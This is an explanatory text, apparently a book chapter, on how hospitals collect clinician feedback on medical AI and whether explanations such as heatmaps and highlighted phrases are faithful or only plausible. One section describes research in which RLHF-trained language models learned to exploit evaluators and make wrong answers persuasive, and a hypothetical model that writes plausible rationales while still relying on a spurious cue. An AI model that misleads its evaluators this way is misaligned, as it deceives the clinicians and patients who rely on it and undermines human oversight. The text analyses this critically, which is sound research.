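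A menu can also leave out the answer a developer most needs. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease fired 1,243 times and that doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. The menu offered plans such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. A doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong had to choose "other" or a plan that didn't express her objection. Disagreement with the recommendation did appear in the 98 free-text comments.

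Hospitals with too many comments to read could have a language model summarise them. *Why do users override alerts?* did this with 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Someone would still have to compare the complaints with the alert's rule, which is how the reviewers in Massachusetts found the faults.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult is a language-model tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. It reads the electronic record during a visit, and the model (GPT-4o in the version studied) returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician may open, and red marks a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

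Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a rollout to about half of Penda's clinicians from January to April 2025. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and some of its employees were co-authors. They report feedback from three of the routes in the table:

- **Votes.** Clinicians voted on 19,493 of 155,450 responses (12.5%), and 94.5% of the votes were thumbs up.
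- **Surveys.** At the end, 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said it did so substantially.
- **Expert review.** Penda's quality team had graded 100 outputs of an earlier version from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not analyse the last one.

After surveys and group discussions in the first month, Penda changed the prompts and alert thresholds so that the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't have. Staff also watched clinicians at work and found that responses often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. A thumbs-down vote could have signaled a problem without identifying the delay as the cause.

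The votes were also a poor guide to what clinicians did. In the first two weeks, about 87% of votes were thumbs up. Yet at the start of the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician had access to the tool. For clinicians without access, the software generated the alerts but hid them. Votes covered all three colours, and red alerts did not display reliably at first, so clinicians may have liked the responses they saw and missed others. After technical fixes, coaching and feedback that compared each clinician with colleagues, the rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest.

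Evidence suggests that the tool improved recorded care. Independent physicians reviewed 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Their agreement on individual errors was only fair, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. The study compared AI Consult with no AI Consult, so it can't show whether the rationales contributed anything beyond the colours and suggested actions.

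*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether the tool benefited patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a non-significant 23% decrease, but does not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. One of the trial's authors told reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people.

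The trial's expert review of 1,000 red alerts is more informative about the advice than the votes. The panel rated 91.8% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partially in 57.3%. The panel thought their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Votes alone could not have shown this, because a clinician can approve of a warning and then ignore it, or ignore it without voting.

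### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's whole record. It opened to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can vote on each response, and that a thumbs down opens a text box for describing the error. A thumbs up does not, so developers learn more about why responses fail than about why they succeed. About 5% of users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive.

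The team sorts the votes by task. Summaries of a patient's history, one of the most common tasks, received 72.6% thumbs up, compared with 95.6% for lists of obstacles to discharging a patient. These differences help the team decide where to look for problems, though they don't show how serious the problems are.

Shah and colleagues also checked each claim in a sample of 719 summaries against the patients' records. On average, a summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Users had not necessarily voted on these summaries, and some of the errors may have been trivial. But a clinician who asks for a summary often hasn't read the record, so she can't easily notice a wrong date or laboratory value. Her thumbs up may only mean that the summary was readable and had the right headings.

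ChatEHR also runs fixed tasks automatically, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For these tasks, clinicians record whether they agree with the recommendation or found errors in the model's reasoning. The team adds their answers to a set of test cases and reruns it when a model changes, so a clinician's judgement can influence which model the hospital uses a year later.

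### Feedback on the explanation itself

Few of these systems collect ratings of the explanation separately from the advice. In AI Consult, one vote covers the colour, the rationale and the suggested action. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinician who spoke to reporters, saw a yellow alert to check a baby's heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A thumbs up for that alert might mean that she thought the warning was right, found the reason useful, or was glad to have found the defect.

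Stanford's question about errors in reasoning comes closest to feedback on an explanation. But the approval figures that Shah and colleagues report for two automated tasks, 81% for hospice care and 77.9% for a surgical service, reflect agreement that the patient might be suitable, so they are ratings of the advice. A clinician who reports a reasoning error may have spotted a misread scan or a guideline applied to the wrong patient, but her report does not test the explanation's faithfulness.

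After a vote, the software could easily ask a second question about whether the problem was the advice, the reason given for it, or both. A hospital could then separate good advice with a bad reason from bad advice with a persuasive one, although clinicians would probably respond less often if asked more questions.

### Who votes

Response rates vary widely, partly because developers count different things.

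| System | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Responses that received a vote | 12.5% |
| ChatEHR | Users who gave feedback | About 5% |
| Language model in another hospital record system | Users who voted | 1.6% |
| AI scribe, which drafts visit notes | Physicians who submitted feedback | 11.7% |
| Genomics assistant that requested a report on each analysis | Reports per conversation | 86.5% |

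The 1.6% comes from *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), which warns that users who vote may differ from those who don't in ways that can't be detected from the data. The scribe figure comes from *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), in which 415 of 470 physicians submitted no feedback and one submitted 151 pieces. A single sleep specialist wrote so many comments that sleep medicine appeared as a separate group of problems in the analysis, though the tool may have been no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

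A low response rate matters more because voters are not a random sample. People are more likely to vote when an output annoys or impresses them. In the invented example below, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, and doctors would approve of 800 if asked about every one.

| Doctor's opinion | Outputs | Share who vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressed | 100 | 30% | 30 up |
| Satisfied | 700 | 2% | 14 up |
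| Slightly dissatisfied | 150 | 2% | 3 down |
| Annoyed | 50 | 40% | 20 down |

The hospital receives 67 votes, of which 44 are thumbs up, so approval appears to be 66% when it is really 80%. If the annoyed doctors then decide complaining is pointless and only 10% of them vote the next month, their thumbs down fall from 20 to 5, and apparent approval rises to 85% without any change in the tool. The hospital can't correct for this because it sees only the votes, not the share of each group that voted.

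AI Consult's share of thumbs-down votes fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. The responses may well have got better, since Penda was improving the prompts at the time, but the share could also have fallen because dissatisfied clinicians stopped voting. Approval across all responses could have been anywhere from 12%, if every missing vote had been a thumbs down, to 99%, if every one had been a thumbs up. Neither extreme is plausible, but the votes alone can't rule out most of the values in between. The survey is easier to interpret because, even if all 21 clinicians who didn't answer thought the tool was no help, 63% of the whole group said it improved their care.

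More votes of the same kind would not solve the problem. It would be better to pick 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random and make sure a doctor rates each one. If true approval is 80%, the result will be within about 8 percentage points of 80% in 19 samples out of 20. High response rates are possible when people know that someone expects an answer. In the deployment described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants submitted 96 reports for 111 conversations. They had agreed to take part in a study, though, and a busy clinic might struggle to match that rate.

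Random sampling removes only the bias that comes from who responds. If a doctor doesn't notice that a summary gives the wrong potassium level, she will approve of it whether she volunteers a vote or a researcher asks for one.

### When ratings become a training signal

So far, people have read the feedback and decided what to change, but developers can also use ratings to train a model directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its outputs receive higher predicted ratings. This improves the answers if raters reliably recognise good ones, but it also reinforces confident wrong answers if raters approve of them.

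Training on clinicians' votes may make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. Suppose a version of the invented Northside model, which relied on the letter N, writes rationales for radiologists to vote on. They approve of "there is a shadow in the lower right lung" and reject "there is an N in the corner". Training on their votes would teach the model to write about lungs. Unless the training also changed how the model made its diagnosis, the model would still use the N, and the hospital would lose the clue that could have exposed the fault.

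*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives experimental evidence that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained language models to answer questions and write programs, with a reward that imperfectly measured correctness. The models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because nothing in the training rewarded good explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A hospital that chose between these models by approval could therefore pick the less accurate one. The tasks were not medical, and doctors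 may be harder to mislead about medicine than the evaluators were about these questions and programs. But doctors have less time, and they often don't learn the right answer until days later, if at all.

AI Consult used a general model with Penda's instructions and no special training, and the feedback led to changes in those instructions. This is a milder use of ratings than training a model on them, but it can push the answers in the same direction. Suppose a clinic tests two prompts that each give 80 correct and 20 wrong answers. Clinicians approve 70 correct and 4 wrong answers from a cautious prompt, and 78 correct and 14 wrong answers from a confident one. The confident prompt gets more approvals, 92 to 74, although it is no more accurate and its errors are harder to spot. If experts also checked a random sample of the approved answers, they would find some of the errors that the clinicians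 had missed. A large enough sample would also show that about 15% of the approved answers from the confident prompt were wrong, compared with about 5% from the cautious one.

Clinicians can also adapt their notes to what a model rates highly. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Kenyan visits, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while physicians found 12.7% fewer. They suggest that Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, may explain the gap. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks writing notes that a language model checked, and they may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. A real improvement that physicians were less likely to notice would produce the same gap.

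## Heatmaps on medical images: plausible against faithful

Nobody at Penda or Stanford could compare a clinician's thumbs up with what the language model used to produce its answer. Heatmaps are easier to check, because researchers can alter the image or the network and recalculate the output. One group did this for brain tumour scans and asked neurosurgeons to rate the same heatmap methods.

### How a heatmap is made

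An image classifier computes a score for each diagnosis from the image's pixel values. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how much a score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening one pixel by one unit raises the pneumonia score by 0.02 and brightening another changes nothing, the first pixel gets a strong colour and the second gets none. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image.

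Grad-CAM uses gradients at a coarser level. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe how it works for a network that reads chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels:

1. The network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. In each cell, 1,024 channels record how strongly different learned patterns are present.
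2. The software calculates how much the pneumonia score depends on each channel, averaged over the grid. This is the channel's weight, which is negative if the pattern lowers the score.
3. In each cell, the software multiplies every channel's value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose there are only four cells and two channels. Channel A has a weight of 2 and values of 0, 0, 0 and 4. Channel B has a weight of −1 and values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The cells' weighted totals are −3, −1, −1 and 7, so the heatmap has one bright cell and three blank ones. A radiologist can't tell from the heatmap that the blank cells cancelled five of the seven points in favour of pneumonia.

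For networks of this type, Chapagai and colleagues show that the values in the full map, including the negative ones, add up to the pneumonia score apart from a constant and a scaling factor. This ties the map closely to the output, but only through the last layers of the network. Each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, and in a deep network its value can also depend on pixels well outside that square. A bright cell over the lung may therefore contain information from elsewhere in the image.

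Other methods don't use gradients. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the results. These methods are slow. In one set of tests on brain scans, Grad-CAM took less than a second per heatmap, LIME about seven minutes and occlusion nearly half an hour.

### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

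The most common test is to delete what the heatmap marks. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, blank out the most strongly coloured part of every test image, measure the model's accuracy, and repeat with the next part until nothing is left. They plot accuracy against the share deleted and calculate the area under the curve. If the heatmap marks what the model relies on, accuracy should collapse early and the area should be small.

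Accuracy would eventually fall whatever the researchers deleted, so they repeat the test with shuffled heatmaps and subtract the real heatmaps' area from the shuffled heatmaps' area. For one brain tumour model, the area was 0.87 with shuffled heatmaps and 0.18 with heatmaps from a method called Shapley value sampling, a difference of 0.68 when calculated from unrounded figures. Heatmaps from another method, feature permutation, did no better than shuffled ones, with areas of 0.74 for the shuffled heatmaps and 0.75 for the real ones.

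One weakness is that a partly blank scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail for that reason alone. Shuffling the heatmap only partly controls for this, because the deleted points are then scattered, while those marked by a real heatmap often form a connected region.

A different test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of two networks, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other), so Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did badly on everyday photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). Its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised, and they resembled a drawing of the edges in the picture. Such a map can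 look convincing on a medical scan, because doctors expect to see the edges of organs and tumours. However, passing the test shows only that the map depends in some way on what the model learned.

Researchers can also build a model for which they know the image features it relies on. Jin and colleagues made artificial brain scans in which the shape of the tumour indicated the diagnosis. On one type of MRI scan, called T1C, the shape always matched the diagnosis, and on another, called FLAIR, it matched 70% of the time. When they made the two scans disagree, the trained network followed T1C almost every time. A faithful heatmap should therefore colour the tumour on the T1C scan. Guided Backpropagation did best, with 49% of its colour on that scan inside the tumour, compared with 3% for SmoothGrad and 2% for Grad-CAM.

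### Doctors' ratings of brain tumour heatmaps

In these studies, the model classifies tumours called gliomas as lower-grade or high-grade from four types of MRI scan. In the first study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh asked five neurosurgical residents and one fellow to rate heatmaps from 16 methods. They rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement, so the ratings were directly about plausibility. The heatmaps were for two patients, one whom the model had classified correctly and one whom it had misclassified.

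One doctor gave a heatmap 75 out of 100 because it highlighted the tumour on the FLAIR scan, and deducted 25 because the doctor would have preferred it to emphasise T1C. That preference is reasonable for reading a brain scan, but if the model relied on FLAIR, the doctor penalised the heatmap for accurately showing what the model used.

The researchers also ran a deletion test and the artificial-scan test on all 16 methods. The table shows six of the methods, including those with the highest and lowest scores in each column.

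| Method | Doctors' average rating (0 to 1) | Deletion test (0 = no better than random) | Artificial scans (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradient | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Doctors rated the plain gradient above LIME, although LIME came first in the deletion test and the plain gradient barely beat random colours. Across all 16 methods, the published averages give a correlation of −0.19 between the doctors' ratings and the deletion scores, and 0.27 between the ratings and the artificial-scan scores. With so few methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. So there is no sign that the ratings tracked faithfulness, but the data can't rule out a moderate relationship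 in either direction.

The ratings were not very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement among raters, was 0.16. The standard deviation for the plain gradient was as large as its average rating.

The faithfulness scores are also questionable. LIME came first in the deletion test but did very badly on the artificial scans. In the larger study that followed, Jin and colleagues compared the two tests' rankings of the methods and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.05). The tests used different models and images, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, doctors' ratings can't be expected to match both measures when the measures disagree this much.

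The larger study, published in a journal in 2023, included 30 neurosurgeons. This time the researchers reported the correlation between the ratings and a computed measure of plausibility, the share of the heatmap's colour that fell inside a tumour outline drawn by physicians. The correlation was 0.57, and it rose to 0.59 when they gave more weight to the types of scan that mattered most to the model. Software can therefore predict moderately well what doctors will think of a heatmap, which would help developers who can't survey 30 neurosurgeons, although a high score is evidence only of plausibility.

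Agreement was better than among the six trainees, but the alpha of 0.53 was still below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa was 0.009, probably because it treats scores as unrelated categories, so 70 and 75 count as complete disagreement.

Jin and colleagues also tested 12 of the methods on a model that detects torn cartilage in knee scans. In the deletion test, every method scored between −0.05 and 0, no better than shuffled heatmaps, whereas the best methods had scored around 0.5 for brain tumours. The methods' rankings on the two tasks were not significantly related. Developers therefore can't assume that a heatmap method that did well on one model will be faithful for another.

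In the first study, the researchers noticed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's diagnosis according to whether the heatmap looked reasonable. If the heatmap method is unfaithful, a doctor who does this may reject a correct diagnosis because of a misleading heatmap.

The approach could work with a faithful method if wrong diagnoses came with less plausible heatmaps. Jin and colleagues tested this with their computed plausibility score. For brain tumours, 6 of the 16 methods scored significantly higher when the model was right. The gap was largest for occlusion, with medians of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped so much that a doctor could learn little from a single heatmap. High-grade tumours also generally had more plausible heatmaps, which distorted the comparison. When the researchers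 analysed each predicted grade separately, two methods still showed a difference for high-grade predictions and none did for lower-grade ones. No method showed a difference on the knee scans.

A test of usefulness gave a similarly modest result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap from SmoothGrad, the method that the six trainees had rated highest. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it might have come from another look at the scan, since the conditions came one after another.

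### The argument against plausibility

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh went on to argue that developers should stop using plausibility to choose or train explainable AI (XAI) methods. The practice is common. They cite *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

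Their main worry is misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong outputs. Every model makes mistakes. If a developer picks the method whose explanations look best overall, its explanations of mistakes will look better too, and doctors will accept more of those mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar view in 2020, when they called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

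The argument comes with a theorem about whether a doctor and an AI system together can outperform both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 70%. She accepts the AI's advice in 60% of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and decides the others herself. Together they are right in

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

of cases. If she accepts more of the advice, the figure rises towards 80% but can't pass it. More plausible explanations would at best turn her into someone who always agrees with the AI. According to the theorem, this happens whenever plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right.

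Now suppose the explanations look better when the AI is right, so she accepts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. Out of 100 cases, she accepts 72 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. She decides the remaining 22 herself and gets about 15 right, for about 87 correct answers in total. Their second theorem, which gives the conditions for doing better together, covers this kind of situation.

The first theorem's weak point is that acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation is. Real doctors also know which cases they are good at. If a doctor overrules the AI mainly on cases where she is confident, she and the AI could together beat 80% even with useless explanations. That improvement would come from her own knowledge, so it wouldn't justify using plausibility as a criterion.

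The usual defence of plausibility is that people can't use what they can't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and wanted ones related to the care they were giving. It suggests that losing some algorithmic detail may be worth it, although one of the experts it quotes warned that a false explanation in medicine could be fatal.

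Jin, Li and Hamarneh have a good answer to the claim that plausibility is necessary. They describe a model that tells bees from flies, with a heatmap that marks a flower beside the insect. The heatmap is confusing on its own, but a caption that names the flower as the reason makes the model's decision understandable, even though a flower is a poor reason to call an insect a bee. Similarly, a radiologist at the invented Northside hospital would easily understand "the model used the letter N".

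I think an implausible explanation is useful only because someone compares it with what she knows. A heatmap that highlights the letter N alarms a radiologist because she knows that letters don't cause pneumonia. Doctors can use a heatmap to check a diagnosis only by judging whether it is plausible. Jin, Li and Hamarneh largely accept this. They allow plausibility as an intermediate step, as long as the goal is to help users with tasks such as spotting errors.

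The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to use the ratings. The guidelines by Jin and colleagues put faithfulness first, the reverse of the order in the FDA researchers' framework. The next criterion is whether explanations are plausible when the output is right and implausible when it is wrong. By that standard, a method rated 4.5 out of 5 for plausibility on both right and wrong outputs is worse than one rated 4.0 on right outputs and 2.0 on wrong ones, even though the first method has the higher average.

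### Radiologists' own markings on chest X-rays

Many researchers skip the ratings and compare heatmaps with marks that radiologists have made on the same images. One method measures how much the coloured area overlaps with an outline of the disease. Another, the pointing game, counts a hit if the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline.

Both measure plausibility, because the radiologist's outline doesn't depend on the model. Northside's heatmap over the letter N would score zero, even though it is faithful.

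*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking instead of outlines. Radiologists' gaze maps scored 0.63 for similarity to one another, while heatmaps from versions of Grad-CAM scored between 0.19 and 0.44 for similarity to the gaze maps. But people tend to look at the middle of any picture, and on a version of the score that corrects for this, the radiologists' similarity to one another fell to 0.03. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from where chests appear in X-rays, so gaze is a poor standard for judging heatmaps unless researchers make this correction.

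*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) provides a benchmark that includes marks by a separate group of radiologists, so researchers can compare heatmaps with human performance. Chapagai and colleagues used this benchmark in 2026 to test newer networks. For 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford, the radiologists' chosen points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network, the older kind of image model, and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer.

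The hit rates behind these averages vary widely between diseases. For the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts on X-rays from the NIH and 5% for thickening of the lung lining on X-rays from Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to hit because it is big and in a predictable place.

### Whether an odd heatmap warns doctors

A heatmap can act as a warning only if it tends to look wrong when the diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases that the models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to examine.

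Each heatmap's score measured how concentrated its colour was on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the colour, the score is 0.96 / 0.60 = 1.6. Evenly spread colour scores 1. The convolutional network's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms.

The next table compares how well this score and the convolutional network's own confidence separated the network's correct findings from its false alarms. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

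| Site | Heatmap score | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The researchers combined the heatmap score with the model's confidence, using NIH data to decide how much weight each should get. Adding the heatmap score made the results worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong in the NIH data but more often right in Hanoi. The researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for both networks at all three sites. A hospital would do better to display the model's confidence, although that is also only a modest guide.

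This measure of plausibility is crude. A heatmap over the wrong lung gets the top score, though a radiologist would probably object to it. Chapagai and colleagues show that checking only the general location of the colour misses most errors. They did not test any readers, so their results don't show whether experts would catch more.

In a vignette study published in JAMA in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each was asked to read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

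The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, to measure how well they did alone. They assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Random assignment determined which clinicians also saw heatmaps: 226 did and 231 did not. For the biased predictions, the heatmaps marked areas irrelevant to the disease, so an attentive clinician could notice the fault.

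| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. Chapagai and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations don't protect readers from a misleading model, which is fair for heatmaps shown briefly to people with no special training in reading them. By contrast, the researchers who found COVID-19 models using the labels at the edge of the X-ray were looking for faults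 and could compare many heatmaps from the same model.

Jabbour and colleagues did not ask the clinicians to rate the heatmaps, so the study can't show whether low ratings would have identified the biased model. Some clinicians may have noticed nothing odd and would have rated its heatmaps highly. Others may have thought the heatmap was nonsense but followed the prediction anyway, perhaps because they blamed the heatmap and not the model. A hospital that collected ratings would get a useful warning only from the second group, even though both groups had made the same wrong diagnosis.

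## Medical coding: a clinician's ratings copied by a machine

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers have tried to get software to supply the ratings instead, including in medical coding. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and someone assigns a code from the International Classification of Diseases to each diagnosis and procedure. Hospitals use the codes for billing and research. Coding by hand is slow and prone to error, so developers train models to do it and to highlight a phrase in the summary that supports each code.

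### One physician and 400 phrases

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes CAML, a model trained on 47,724 discharge summaries from intensive care patients. The summaries averaged about 1,500 words and 16 codes each, out of nearly 9,000 possible codes. For each code, CAML gives every short stretch of text an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the stretches with the largest weights count most towards the prediction. The explanation is the four-word phrase with the largest weight, plus five words on either side for context.

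A physician then judged phrases from CAML and three other methods for 100 predicted codes. He saw the code, its description and all four phrases, but not which method had produced each phrase. He selected every phrase that he felt adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

| Method | How it picks the phrase | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative |
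|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Largest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | Wording closest to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Words with the largest weights for that code | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | Phrase that contributes most to the code's score | 36 | 13 |

The first column of counts appears to include the second. With one rater and 100 codes, even the ten-point gap between CAML and the network without attention could be due to chance.

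The code description method is the most revealing because it doesn't use a prediction model. It only searches the summary for words that resemble the code's description, so its phrases can match a model's reasons only by coincidence. Yet the physician accepted slightly more of its phrases than of CAML's. Mullenbach and colleagues note that the method had an unfair advantage because they had removed the cases where it found no matching words. Even so, the result shows that a method can do well on this test without reflecting any model's reasons.

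This is partly because the physician was asked whether the text supported the code, which he could judge without knowing anything about the model. For one code, an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, CAML and logistic regression highlighted the same words, and he rated both as informative. He had little basis for rating them differently, although the two models calculate their predictions in very different ways.

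### A classifier in place of the physician

Three years later, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze wanted to evaluate a new kind of explanation on the same task (*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, 2021). They trained a much simpler model to copy DR-CAML, a variant of CAML that also learns from the codes' descriptions. The simpler model has one linear formula per code, which adds up a weight for each word in the summary. They trained it on DR-CAML's predicted probabilities, not the true codes. Its explanation for a code is the four-word phrase with the largest average weight, again with five words on either side.

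They measured faithfulness by comparing the copy's outputs with DR-CAML's on summaries that neither had seen in training. The copy predicted DR-CAML's codes with an average AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.734 for a linear model trained on the true codes. The correlation between the copy's outputs and DR-CAML's probabilities was 0.794 by one measure and 0.498 by another. Agreement was much weaker when a fixed cut-off was used to assign codes (F1 score of 0.416, where 1 is perfect), probably because the copy's outputs are not true probabilities.

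Agreement on outputs also doesn't fully test an explanation, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For a major depression code, DR-CAML highlighted a passage mentioning a suicide attempt and depression, while the copy highlighted "you were evaluated by psychiatry". If the two passages usually appear in the same summaries, the copy can predict DR-CAML's output well without using the same words.

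To measure plausibility, the researchers needed the physician's opinion of phrases he had never seen. They obtained his original labels and used them to train a classifier to predict whether he would have called a phrase informative. The label file did not record which method had produced each phrase, so they had to reconstruct this. They dropped one of the 100 examples because they couldn't identify its summary.

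The classifier agreed with the physician on 67.2% of phrases left out of its training, with an AUC of 0.726. In that test, the classifier could still learn from his labels for other phrases about the same code. When the researchers left out all four phrases for a code, accuracy fell to 60.6%. Always answering "not informative" would have been right about 55% to 58% of the time.

The classifier classified 65 of the copy's 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML and 44 for CAML. The copy's lead over DR-CAML was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test treated the classifier's predictions as the physician's own answers. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues accounted for the classifier's uncertainty, the 95% intervals overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the copy and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML.

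In the peer-reviewed version, *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022), the copy's score fell from 65 to 52, while DR-CAML's stayed at 48. The researchers now called the methods "essentially indistinguishable" after accounting for uncertainty. This version also swapped the two correlations, giving 0.794 as the rank correlation and 0.498 as the ordinary one.

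Some published examples suggest that the classifier was a worse substitute for the clinician than its accuracy implies. In the 2022 version, a phrase counted as informative if it scored at least 0.45.

| Code | Part of the highlighted phrase | Physician's label | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign body in main bronchus | "bronchoscopy performed showing large mucus plug" | Highly informative | 0.38 |
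| Systolic heart failure | "pump systolic dysfunction" | Highly informative | 0.39 |
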